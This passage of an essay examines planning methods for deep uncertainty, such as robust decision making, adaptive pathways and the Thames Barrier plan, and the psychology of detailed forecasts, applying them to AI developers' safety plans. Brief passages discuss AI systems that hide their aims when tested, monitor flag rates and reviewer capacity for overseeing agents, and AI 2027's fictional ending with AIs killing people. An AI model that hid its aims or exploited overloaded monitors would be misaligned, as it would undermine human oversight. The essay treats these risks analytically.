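That decision is defensible, since the river has been drying for decades, but it is still a judgment about likelihood, which users of this method try to avoid making. Some people thought the set was too optimistic even without the wet sequences. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reported that experts and water managers complained that the flow estimates in the agency's January draft made no allowance for future scarcity caused by climate change.

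A strategy that succeeds in 60% of the 400 sequences doesn't have a 60% chance of success, because that share depends on which sequences the analysts included. About half of the sequences, for example, are drier than the average since 1988 only because the analysts assembled the set that way. The Bureau of Reclamation notes that scientists have no agreed way to assign probabilities to future flows.

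The agency reduced the problem by sorting the futures by how dry they were and reporting results for each group. In the driest group, flows over the next decade average less than 10 million acre-feet a year. The option that best protected Lake Powell in that group kept it above a critical level in 87% of months. The agency's preferred option did so in 62% of months, and three others did so in 72%, 35% and 20%. The options that protected the lake best also delivered less water to users. The number of wet futures elsewhere in the set doesn't affect these figures, and a reader who thinks such a drought very unlikely can look at a different group.

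Despite better analysis of the trade-offs, the seven Colorado River states had not agreed on long-term rules after four years of consultation. The Bureau of Reclamation therefore prefers a ten-year framework within which officials would write new operating rules about every two years. Robust decision making can keep people from arguing about forecasts when they really disagree about something else, but it hasn't resolved the states' disagreement over who gives up water.

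AI developers and their critics could at least agree on which futures to test. Lempert and colleagues advise analysts to make the set as diverse as possible and to include futures that match the different parties' worldviews. For AI, the set would include a future in which progress is roughly continuous, as Shah expects, and one in which developers get only one attempt and failure is fatal, as Yudkowsky expects. Each side would get to check that the analyst had represented its future fairly.

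### Attempts to apply the method to AI

Two online articles by people in AI governance propose using these methods. *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* introduces policy researchers to simulation models and the search for robust policies. *Rebooting AI Governance* argues for applying these methods to advanced AI, including superintelligence. The first reason it gives is that AI governance deals with a socio-technical system, in which technology, institutions and people's behaviour affect one another. Traditional models handle such systems badly, and the first article recommends kinds of simulation that can represent the interactions.

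Both articles introduce a set of tools. They differ greatly from the Colorado study, which started with a working model of the river. Reclamation could be deeply uncertain about how much water would flow into Lake Mead and still know very well how a given inflow would affect the lake's level. With superintelligence, both the inputs and their relationships to outcomes are uncertain.

Analysts have had some success without a model whose predictions they could trust. In a study published in 2000, David Robalino and Robert Lempert asked whether governments should fight climate change with a carbon tax alone or with a tax and subsidies for clean technology. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs and simulated companies and other energy users deciding whether to adopt new technologies, partly by learning from one another's experience. They assembled 1,611 versions of the future. All of them reproduced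 the economic and energy history of 1950 to 2000, but their projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

This would have been useless as a forecast, but it was good enough to compare the policies. The tax alone did best when new technologies spread easily and climate damage was small. The combination did best otherwise, and its regret was fairly low even when the tax alone did better. The researchers then had a computer search for plausible futures that would contradict their conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. Such a search also partly addresses the worry about hand-picked futures, because it is meant to find the cases the analysts missed.

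The fifty years of data contributed a lot, however, because they ruled out every version of the model that couldn't reproduce them. Researchers would have much less data for checking a model of the path to superintelligence. Some of its uncertain inputs could be rough estimates, such as Larsen's range for how much a cut in research computing would slow AI progress. But the model would also need equations that connect how developers train a system with the goals the system ends up with, and those goals with how it behaves when it knows that people are testing it, and no one has such equations.

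An analyst could write several rival versions of the model and run them all, treating the choice of version as one more uncertainty. That helps when the experts disagree, but not when every version leaves out the same thing. Supporters of exploratory modelling hope it would keep AI governance groups from being surprised the way many people were by the founding of OpenAI. But a model built in 2014 with a fixed list of companies would never have produced that event, however many times anyone ran it. Likewise, if test results in a simulation always reflect a system's real aims, even ten thousand runs will never include a system that hides its aims. A developer could then report that its strategy had succeeded in 98.3% of futures, which would be the kind of false precision that opponents of detailed plans fear.

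The method is more useful now for the parts of a safety plan where we know how the quantities are related, such as the number of reviewers a developer needs to check its agents' suspicious actions. In the earlier example, 50 reviewers could just keep up with 10,000 agents. If the developer doubled the number of agents, the reviewers would fall behind by 10,000 flagged actions a day. They could keep up if the monitor flagged one action in 2,500 instead of one in 1,000, but it would miss more of the actions that matter. With two or three such quantities, a spreadsheet is enough. A real plan might have thirty, including how quickly reviewers tire, how often the monitor fails and how fast the company adds agents. The developer could then use scenario discovery to find the combinations of values that would overwhelm its staff.

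## Adaptive pathways, signposts and triggers

With scenario discovery, analysts can describe the conditions under which a strategy would fail. Someone then has to watch for those conditions and act when they appear. In 2001 Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave, policy analysts who worked with RAND Europe, proposed a way to write both tasks into a plan from the start. Planners now usually call it dynamic adaptive planning.

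### A basic plan and its protection

Planners first state their goals and what would count as success, and choose a basic plan they can begin at once. Then they look for vulnerabilities, which are developments that could ruin the plan. Hedging actions, shaping actions and signposts come from assumption-based planning. Walker and colleagues added mitigating actions for almost certain harms and seizing actions for almost certain opportunities. All four kinds of action start immediately. The planners then set a trigger for each signpost and prepare a response.

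Walker later worked with Jan Kwakkel and Vincent Marchau on an example about Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The example here is a simpler airport with invented numbers. It serves 50 million passengers a year, and its managers want it to serve 70 million in fifteen years without exceeding its legal noise limit. The basic plan is to build a new terminal. The main vulnerability is that one airline carries half the passengers and could move them to another city, since most of them are only changing planes.

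More flights will certainly mean more noise, so the airport insulates nearby houses (mitigating). It builds the terminal in two halves so that it can stop after one (hedging), and offers the airline a long contract on good terms (shaping). It also keeps a strip of land free in case it ever needs another runway. The managers have agreed on these responses:

| Trigger | Prepared response | Type |
|---|---|---|
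| The airline moves 10% of its flights elsewhere | Cut its fees and keep building | Defensive |
| The airline moves 30% of its flights | Cancel the second half of the terminal | Corrective |
| Total traffic grows by more than 6% a year for three years | Start the runway on the reserved land | Capitalising |
| The airline closes its hub | Stop building and write a new plan | Reassessment |

A defensive action leaves the basic plan alone, while a corrective action changes part of it. The managers reassess when an assumption that the whole plan depended on fails. Naming that case beforehand is useful even though they can't yet write the new plan, because with a terminal half built, they might otherwise treat the loss of the hub as one more reason to cut fees.

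### When an action stops being enough

The airport's managers have one main project and a set of repairs for it. Flood planners also face the problem that every defence they build will eventually be too low if the sea keeps rising. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and Judith ter Maat combined dynamic adaptive planning with a method that Haasnoot and others had developed for Dutch water management, and called the result dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Its users ask how long each action will last and what could follow it.

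An action reaches its adaptation tipping point when conditions have changed so much that it no longer meets its objective. In 2010, Jaap Kwadijk and colleagues used this idea to ask how much sea-level rise the existing Dutch defences could cope with, rather than the usual question of how high the sea would be in 2100. Engineers can often estimate that limit fairly well, and their estimate doesn't change whenever climate scientists revise a forecast.

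These tipping points depend on the objective, not on sudden changes in the climate, and the sea may rise smoothly past one. A wall that is too low for people who accept one flood in a thousand years may be high enough for people who accept one in a hundred, so a government can postpone a tipping point by accepting more risk.

Planners draw the actions on a diagram that looks like a metro map. For a small coastal town, the horizontal axis might show sea-level rise from zero to 1.5 metres, with a line above it for each of four actions. Adding sand to the beach works up to 0.3 metres, so its line stops there. The line for a higher sea wall stops at 0.7 metres, and the line for a tidal barrier across the harbour stops at 1.2. The line for relocating homes inland runs to the edge of the map. Vertical lines mark the possible switches. The town can switch from sand to any of the other three actions,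 from the wall to the barrier or relocation, and from the barrier only to relocation.

The town can use or skip each of the three temporary actions, which gives eight routes across the map. The map has no dates on it, so two people who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still use the same map. The sand will be enough for 60 years if the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, and for 20 years if it rises by 15 millimetres a year.

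Early choices can remove routes or make them harder to take. If the council lets a developer build flats on the only good site for the barrier, the town loses four of its eight routes, perhaps decades before anyone would have wanted them. If people feel safe behind the wall and build 2,000 more houses there, the town can still move inland at 0.7 metres, but the move will cost far more and many more voters will oppose it. A planner who compares only the cost of the first action will miss both effects.

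### Where to put the trigger

The town has to decide on its next action well before the present one fails. *Decision-making in our uncertain world* (Curran, Wreford and Logan, 2023), a guide for New Zealand planners, gives the example of a coast that would suffer intolerable damage at 0.8 metres of sea-level rise. It sets the trigger at 0.5 metres, when the authorities must decide, and an earlier signal at 0.2 metres, when they must start studying the options and consulting residents.

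The gap between trigger and failure has to cover the lead time even if things go badly, so

trigger = failure level − (fastest plausible rate of change × lead time).

If building the next defence takes 30 years and the sea could rise by 10 millimetres a year, the town needs a gap of 0.3 metres, which gives Curran and colleagues' trigger of 0.5 metres. If the sea could rise by 15 millimetres a year, the gap must be 0.45 metres and the trigger falls to 0.35 metres. Curran and colleagues suggest using worst-case climate scenarios for this conversion, which is cautious but can make the town decide decades earlier than necessary. If the sea rises by only 4 millimetres a year, the higher trigger would make the town decide 75 years before it needs the defence, and the lower one more than 110 years before.

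The formula also relies on conditions changing in a single direction. A sea that has risen by half a metre is unlikely to fall back, but rainfall or traffic may cross a trigger one year and cross back the next. Curran and colleagues therefore think pathways work best when there is one uncertain condition, it only rises or only falls, and the authorities can build faster than conditions change.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

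The best-known plan of this kind is London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency, England's flood authority, published in 2012. The agency operates the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich that it closes against storm tides. Together with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, the barrier protects about 1.4 million people. At the time, the agency thought the sea would probably rise by 20 to 90 centimetres over the century, and it also considered an extreme case of about two metres.

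The planners worked out how high the defences must be at each stage and attached dates that could move, so they didn't have to choose one of these figures. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* makes clear that the required heights stay the same even if the deadlines change. In *Managing deep uncertainty*, Kwakkel describes this approach as a shift from planning in time to planning based on what people observe.

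The agency closes the Barrier's gates whenever a high tide threatens to spill over the walls upstream. As the sea rises, it must close them more often, until staff no longer have time to maintain them, which is the Barrier's failure condition. The agency has set the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. Its prepared response is to raise the upstream walls, by around 50 centimetres in some places, so that it can let higher tides through and close the Barrier less often.

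The Environment Agency also reviews the plan's indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), its ten-year monitoring review, covers ten indicators: sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, the Barrier's operation, people and property, erosion, habitat, the social and commercial value of the riverside, and attitudes to flood risk.

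Some of the plan's assumptions have their own signpost and response. For example, the projected number of closures depends on staff being able to forecast every high tide to within 20 centimetres by 2040. If they can't, they will have to close the gates as a precaution more often, and the agency may need to raise the upstream walls sooner. In the five years before the review, nearly all forecasts were that accurate.

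The agency must also keep seven options for the Barrier's future open until it chooses one. They include upgrading the Barrier, building a new one downstream, and storing flood water on marshes. The agency has marked out areas of interest of 4 and 7 square kilometres on two stretches of river where a new barrier might go, and it intends to secure rights to land for every option until it picks one. This is expensive in a crowded estuary, but without those rights, a new building such as a warehouse could permanently rule out an option.

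### What the reviews changed

The first full update, in 2023, brought two important deadlines forward. The Environment Agency now plans to raise the upstream walls by 2050 instead of 2065, and to choose an option for the Barrier by 2040 instead of 2050. The chosen option is meant to be working by 2070. According to the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the earlier choice leaves enough time for planning and approval before construction. The original deadline for that choice was therefore too late, and the agency found the mistake 17 years before the new deadline.

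Neither change was triggered by a gauge reading. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, and by 3.6 millimetres a year from 1990. The agency had also adopted the highest official projection, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. The sea had risen about 10 centimetres of that by 2018 and would have to rise nearly 13 millimetres a year from then on to reach the projected level. In both this projection and the one in the original plan, most of the rise comes later, so the measured rate was compatible with both and couldn't show which was right. The agency chose the higher one because so many lives and so much property were at stake.

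The agency brought its deadline for the upstream walls forward by 15 years, based on a model. In *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, Brand and Haigh simulated many possible sequences of tides, surges and river flows to estimate when average closures would reach 50 a year. They included the natural cycles that make tides higher in some years than in others.

One measured value did fall below a threshold set in advance. The agency aims to keep 98% of the fixed defences in their required condition, but the figure fell from 98.6% at the five-year review to 97.5% by 2021. The agency prioritised repairing the defences that had fallen short, a defensive action in Walker's terms. It also recognised that the walls might be wearing out faster than it had assumed when designing the maintenance programme, which was a more serious finding than the half-point shortfall.

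The reviews have run a little late. The Environment Agency promised the updated plan for 2022 and published it in April 2023. It scheduled the fifteen-year review for 2025 and added a summary to its website on 6 August 2026, according to the update log of *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). A delay of about a year matters little when the next deadline is 2040, provided that 2040 is early enough.

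The official deadline for the decision may be too late. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior officials at the agency had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, relayed the report, including an estimate that a new barrier could take as long as 30 years to build. If it took that long, the decision would be needed between 2020 and 2030, at least ten years before the official deadline. The agency's executive director for flood risk said on the record that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the Barrier, but did not give the officials' dates.

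London got the Thames Barrier 29 years after a flood in 1953 created the pressure for one. The authorities chose the site in the late 1960s, work began in 1974 and the gates were ready in 1982.

### Signals in the noise

The number of closures is an appealing signpost for the Barrier because anyone can count them and the limit is a round number, but it varies widely from year to year. The agency closed the gates for flood defence 50 times in the stormy year from mid-2013 to mid-2014, but more than ten times in only two other years up to 2020. The monitoring review found no statistically significant increase. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, reports at least 221 closures since 1982, or about five a year.

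Suppose the true average rose from five closures a year to six. If closures were independent, ten years at the old average would bring 50, give or take about seven, and ten years at the new average would bring 60. The agency couldn't reliably detect the change from a decade of counts. Real closures cluster in stormy winters, which makes the change even harder to detect. If the agency waited until closures averaged 50 a year, it would have no time left to raise the walls. It therefore has to act on a projection, which is easier to dispute than a count.

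The reported figures for 2026 show how wide such disputes could be. Rosanes also relays a Financial Times estimate that closures will reach 50 a year by 2035, fifteen years before the agency's deadline for raising the upstream walls. That would be ten times the long-run average within nine years, and the press accounts don't adequately explain such a large increase. The agency also intends to stop closing the Barrier for smaller river floods by 2035, which should lower the number. But the officials' warning was partly about wear on the gates, which could shorten the Barrier's life before closures average 50 a year.

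River flows were even harder to interpret. The agency found that 93% of the flows it analysed had increased over 30 years, but it couldn't say whether the increases were lasting or due to chance. It decided to keep collecting data.

Noise can also hurry people into acting. The Rhine flooded in December 1993 and again in January 1995, when the Dutch authorities evacuated about 250,000 people. Engineers then added the two floods to their statistics and raised the flow the dikes had to withstand from 15,000 to 16,000 cubic metres a second. The higher standard may have been wise, but the change came from two floods, and a couple of quiet decades could have lowered the estimate.

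### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands has used adaptive planning for its national flood and freshwater policy since about 2010. A Delta Commissioner proposes measures every year, and officials review the main strategies every six years. Between reviews, a Signal Group of specialists from research institutes and government bodies advises the commissioner on whether new measurements or research might require a change.

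The Dutch government's most important signal so far came from Antarctic research. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model in which the ice sheet broke up much faster than most scientists had assumed. The Dutch strategies allowed for about a metre of sea-level rise by 2100, and the Signal Group warned the commissioner that the sea might rise faster. In 2019 the government started a research programme on how long its strategies would last in that case and what could replace them, but it didn't start raising dikes to a new standard. In Curran and colleagues' terms, the government had received a signal without reaching a trigger, and the first six-year review left the main strategies in place.

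Measurements at the Dutch coast were slower to show a change. The global sea level had been rising faster since the early 1990s, but winds and currents in the North Sea move the local level so much that for years nobody could find the acceleration in the tide gauges. David Steffelbauer and colleagues, including Kwakkel, detected it in 2022. They analysed eight records about a century long and found that the rate had increased from 1.7 to 2.7 millimetres a year in the early 1990s. The result was reliable only if the records ran past 2015, so even a good method could not have confirmed the change until more than twenty years after it began.

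In 2018, Haasnoot, Susan van 't Klooster and Jos van Alphen used the Delta Programme as a case to propose that signposts should be measurable, give timely and reliable warning, convince decision-makers, and connect to an institution able to act. Few signposts do well on all of these. A tide gauge is reliable and convincing but gives late warning, while a model of Antarctic ice gives earlier warning but is easier for sceptics to dismiss. The Dutch dealt with this by starting cheap actions, such as research, on weak early evidence and waiting for stronger evidence before taking expensive ones.

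### Who makes the switch

We have less evidence on whether governments will make an expensive switch when the time comes, because most of the large switches are still decades away. Curran and colleagues say one weakness of pathways is that planners currently cannot make future decision-makers follow them. They also warn that an open-ended plan can be hard to fund where laws require plans to specify actions and an end point.

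Their New Zealand case has some of this weakness. The authorities responsible for flood protection on the Hutt River, near Wellington, narrowed a long list of actions to three, which formed six pathways. They rejected one action as too expensive in the short term, consulted the public on the other two, and chose one. They would review that choice after ten years, or earlier if a signal or trigger occurred. The possible triggers included a falling level of service, a change in rainfall intensity and people's ability to cope with repeated floods. Without numbers these are only signposts, and a council that disliked the next step could delay it by judging that residents were still coping.

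The agency can't carry out its Thames plan alone. It maintains only 12% of the fixed defences, which make up 39% of their total length, and other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. In London, an 1879 law lets the agency repair a neglected defence and charge the owner. Outside London, it has no express power to force owners to do maintenance. Rosanes reports that people inside the agency doubt whether the upstream walls can be ready in time, given how many landowners must agree.

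Money is the larger obstacle. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the plan will cost about £16.2 billion from 2023 to 2100, including replacement of the Barrier, which is roughly 50% more than the 2012 estimate. Officials reportedly estimate that a new barrier would cost at least £20 billion, more than the agency's entire budget. Nobody has yet said who would pay. It is too early to call this a refusal to switch, but ministers could delay the decision for years without openly rejecting the plan.

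They could also lower the objective. Under its published policies, the agency already accepts increasing flood risk in some outer marshes, where few people live. If a government did the same for central London just as the bill arrived, it would technically have kept to its plan.

### A checklist for adaptive plans

These cases suggest nine things to look for in any adaptive plan. The Thames plan has most of them, though some are stronger than others.

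| Item | In the Thames plan | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Objective and failure condition | An agreed level of flood risk; no more than 50 closures a year on average | People can describe any outcome as acceptable |
| First actions | Maintain the defences and secure land | Options disappear while staff watch the signposts |
| Load-bearing assumptions | Tide forecasts accurate to 20 centimetres by 2040 | Staff don't know what to monitor, or why |
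| Signposts | Ten indicators | The first news of a change is the damage |
| Trigger values | The projected date of 50 closures a year; 98% of defences in the required condition | Every reading leaves room to wait |
| Prepared action for each trigger | Raise upstream walls; repair failing defences | Design work begins after the need is urgent |
| Who decides, and by when | The agency and its partners choose an option by 2040; funding is unsettled | Each party waits for another |
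| Lead time | Up to 30 years for a new barrier, by the latest report | The trigger may be too late to help |
| Revision rule | Review every five years, update every ten | Triggers go out of date, or move whenever a reading approaches them |

The items depend on one another. Calculating a trigger requires a failure condition and a lead time, and a trigger has no effect unless someone has the authority and money to carry out the response. An organisation that lacks one item will have to make it up under pressure, when those involved have most to lose from an honest answer. People sometimes improvise well. In 1944 General Groves had a thermal diffusion plant running within months, but he had an enormous budget and could tell within weeks whether the plant worked.

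Advocates of pathways disagree about how firmly to fix the prepared action. Curran and colleagues prefer a portfolio of actions from which people choose when the trigger is reached, because a fixed sequence would commit them to values and budgets they may no longer have. The Thames plan takes this approach to the Barrier. It still meets the requirement to prepare an action in advance, which a promise to study the matter later would not, because the agency has worked out seven options and intends to keep land for them.

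The main point critics of AI developers can take from adaptive planning is that a developer still has to be specific when it says it will adapt. It can leave out the date when it expects superintelligence and the method it hopes will be working by then. But it needs more explicit conditions than a developer with a single fixed plan, because each assumption its plan depends on needs its own signpost, trigger, response and decision-maker.

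Those conditions can contain exact numbers without being falsely precise. The limit of 50 closures a year is a decision about when a busy barrier becomes too hard to maintain. The engineers could have chosen 45 or 55 and needn't believe that the fiftieth closure is special, but they have to explain why they chose a number in that range and what evidence would make them change it.

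## Does detail create unwarranted confidence?

A critic of detailed plans could accept that a well-explained number isn't falsely precise but still object that few people read the explanation. The critic could argue that a document full of steps and dates persuades readers by looking thorough, and that its writers persuade themselves while writing it. Psychologists have tested most parts of this claim, and the results differ between readers and writers and depend on what the detail describes.

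### Longer stories can seem likelier

A Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet diplomatic relations can't be more probable than the break alone, because every future containing both events contains the break. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a test of the rule on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

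Canadian students made the same error about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. They put the chance of such a flood anywhere in North America at 2.2%, but the chance of one caused by an earthquake in California at 3.1%.

An added detail makes an outcome seem more likely mainly when it seems to explain that outcome. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the heart attack and the age referred to two different men, only 29% made the error.

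Other researchers have reproduced the basic effect many times. They disagree about how much of it comes from people understanding "probable" or "and" differently from the experimenters. The effect usually shrinks when experimenters ask how many people out of 100 fit each description.

The Istanbul result is also limited because no forecaster saw both versions. Those who read only about a suspension may not have thought of anything that could cause one. In that case their estimate was too low, and the forecasters who read about Poland learned something useful. The experiment can't show which group was more accurate.

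Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but misleading as the main way of judging its probability. They argued that a plan's success makes a good story because it follows one sequence of likely steps. The plan can also fail in many ways, each of them unlikely, and nobody can describe them all. People therefore tend to overrate the chance of success, which is why the result of Dickens's multiplication of eight conditions seems surprisingly low.

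Yudkowsky, who wants developers to write down their plans, is also one of the best-known popularisers of this warning. In *Burdensome Details* he imagines a futurist describing an arms race with China and asks how the futurist knows it will be China. These positions are compatible, because a reader can ask where a detail came from only if the author has included it.

### Explaining an outcome makes it more believable

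Writing a detailed plan may inflate confidence more than reading one. In 1977 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and colleagues gave people the case histories of real psychiatric patients and asked them to explain a later event in a patient's life, such as a suicide or a run for political office. The participants then rated the event as more likely than others did, even if they had known all along that it was hypothetical. In a similar experiment just before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll found that people asked to imagine Jimmy Carter winning gave Carter a better chance than people asked to imagine Gerald Ford winning.

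Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and concluded that people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true in order to explain it, and afterwards find it hard to see the evidence any other way. An employee who spends a month writing about how a company will align superintelligence could become more confident without learning anything.

In 1995 Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that the bias shrank when people also had to explain a second plausible outcome, even if it wasn't the opposite of the first. Their result favours plans with branches over plans with a single path, since writing a branch requires explaining how events could turn out differently.

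### What vague words cost

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to evaluate the plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but wrote that it had "a fair chance". *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the report's author had meant "not too good", while Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. The vague wording gave him more confidence than the Chiefs' estimate warranted.

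Friedman and colleagues measured how much vagueness reduces accuracy, using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament held between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 forecasters had answered 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The researchers scored each forecast by its squared error, known as the Brier score, so lower scores are better. For example, a 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

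They then rounded every forecast as if its author had used words. Phrases such as "we judge" tell a reader only that something is more likely than not, which divides the scale into two halves. A forecast of 95% then becomes 75%, the middle of the upper half. If the event happens, the score worsens from 0.0025 to 0.0625. The researchers also tried three levels of confidence, and the seven phrases that American intelligence agencies recommend, such as "likely" and "very likely". The average increase in error was:

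| Forecasters | Seven phrases | Three levels | Two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters (the top 2%) | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentage increases in error are so large partly because their errors were already tiny. On the median question, rounding their forecasts into two equal bins raised their error by 142%. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be justified, but that vague categories lose information from the most accurate forecasters.

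For most forecasters, seven well-defined phrases were nearly as accurate as exact percentages, so a developer loses little information by writing "60 to 70%" instead of 64%, but much more by writing that a safety method "may" work. The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, so the results support putting numbers on next quarter's tests. They don't establish that anyone can usefully distinguish a 60% chance of aligning superintelligence from a 70% chance.

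### How readers and writers respond to numbers

People treat precision as a sign of confidence. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues found in 2014 that people prefer advice from someone who gives an exact figure rather than a round one, and think that person is more confident. Earlier, Charles Zhang and Norbert Schwarz found that people expect an estimate to be closer to the truth when it is stated in finer units, such as 52 weeks instead of one year. A developer that writes "March 2028" may therefore convey more certainty than it intends.

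This does not necessarily make readers reckless. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether it does in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, a study of 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. In the first of two experiments, participants read about possible operations, including a raid to free hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be in the building, and others read that there was a 65% chance. Participants then rated their support for the operation from 1 to 7.

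Numbers made the online participants less willing to approve the operations, by 0.45 points on average. In one group of 199 officials, average support for the hostage raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In the other group of officials, numbers did not significantly change overall support. Numbers did not consistently increase support in any version of any scenario. However, every participant in the hostage scenario read that the estimates were subjective and based on incomplete information, so the result may not apply to numbers given without such a warning.

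In the second experiment, participants made their own estimates on 35 foreign policy questions. Some used percentages and others chose from seven phrases. Officials who used percentages had 14% more error, and online participants 11% more, mainly because they more often gave answers close to 0% or 100%. Among participants better than the median, the two groups were about equally accurate. Using percentages therefore led the weaker estimators to overstate what they knew.

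Training may reduce overconfidence. In *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgments by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, but two minutes of training improved their judgments significantly. Anyone who asks a developer's staff for probabilities could at least start with similar training.

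### Plans and deadlines

The planning fallacy is people's belief that their own project will go to plan, even when they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their final-year theses. Those who finished had expected to need 33.9 days on average, but took 55.5. Their average estimate for how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it could was only 48.6 days.

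To find out why, the researchers had other students think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for doing the work, 7% were about past experience, and only 3% were about problems that might arise. The students planned in some detail, but nearly all of that detail was about how the work would succeed.

In another experiment by Buehler and colleagues, 123 students had to complete a computer exercise. Those given no special instructions expected to finish in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Recalling earlier assignments barely changed the predictions of a second group. A third group also had to describe how this exercise could take as long as their earlier ones had. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. Their predictions were no longer biased, since they were as likely to be too long as too short, but individual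 predictions were still off by about two days, as in the other groups.

The fallacy didn't extend to predictions about other people's work. Observers made more use of the other person's past record and tended to overestimate the delay. A developer and its outside critics may therefore be biased in opposite directions about the same timetable.

Breaking a task into parts can make people less optimistic about how long it will take, so detailed planning does not simply cause optimism. In a 2004 study, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they had to buy for gave longer, more realistic estimates. Kruger and Evans called breaking a task down in this way "unpacking", and found similar effects with tasks such as formatting a document and getting ready for a date.

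Later results are less consistent. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas gave 152 Italian students a version of the formatting task. Mentioning slow steps, such as inserting phonetic symbols, tended to raise their estimates, while mentioning quick ones, such as adding italics, lowered them. Naming steps that people would have thought of anyway made no difference. Other researchers found that unpacking raised people's predictions of their own spending even when the original predictions had been accurate, making them worse. *Backward planning*, a paper on a related method, describes the results of unpacking tests as mixed.

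Some kinds of planning increase optimism. Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* describes a study in which Buehler and colleagues asked people when they would finish their Christmas shopping. Those who also had to specify where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while the others expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

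People added different kinds of detail in the two shopping studies. In one, they listed the people they had to buy for, which shows how much work there is. A safety plan does the same when it lists everything a developer must have working before it trains a more capable model. In the other, they scheduled shops and times, which describes the work going smoothly. The equivalent in a safety plan is a timeline on which each method arrives just before the company needs it.

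The direction of planning also seems to matter. In *Backward planning*, people who started from the finished task and worked back through the steps predicted longer completion times than people who planned forwards, and seemed to think more about obstacles. OpenAI rejects working backwards from hypothetical end states because nobody knows what those states will be. That is a real difficulty, but the experiments suggest that working backwards can still reveal how much has to happen first.

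### Admitting uncertainty

Some companies may fear that readers will stop trusting a plan full of ranges and doubts. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested how stating uncertainty affects trust, in five experiments with 5,780 participants. People read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. One experiment used a real article on the BBC News website. Readers who saw a numerical range noticed that the figure was uncertain, but their trust in it and its source fell little or not at all. Trust fell more when the text said only that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. John Kerr and colleagues later repeated the test in several countries and again found that ranges did little harm to trust.

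Admitting uncertainty may also protect trust later. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues showed people confident or uncertain announcements about the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines, followed by information that contradicted them. People who read the confident announcements lost more trust. AI developers should expect to contradict their own plans fairly often, so they have a practical reason to use ranges from the start.

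Unlike readers of official statistics, investors and politicians reading about superintelligence often have a strong reason to want a particular answer, and they may quote the end of the range that suits them.

### AI 2027

No experiment has tested how people respond to a detailed document about superintelligence, but one such document has had a very large audience. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, which later wrote Plan A, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In March 2027 the company has an AI that programs better than its best engineers. By September another AI surpasses its best researchers, and superintelligence follows around the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the race with China continues and the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people survive.

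AI 2027, a scenario led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, was published with long supplements explaining its forecasts. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that their uncertainty grew substantially after 2026, and that the scenario showed roughly their most likely year, not their median. The two can differ a lot. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 80% chance that the event happens in another year or never. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected it later.

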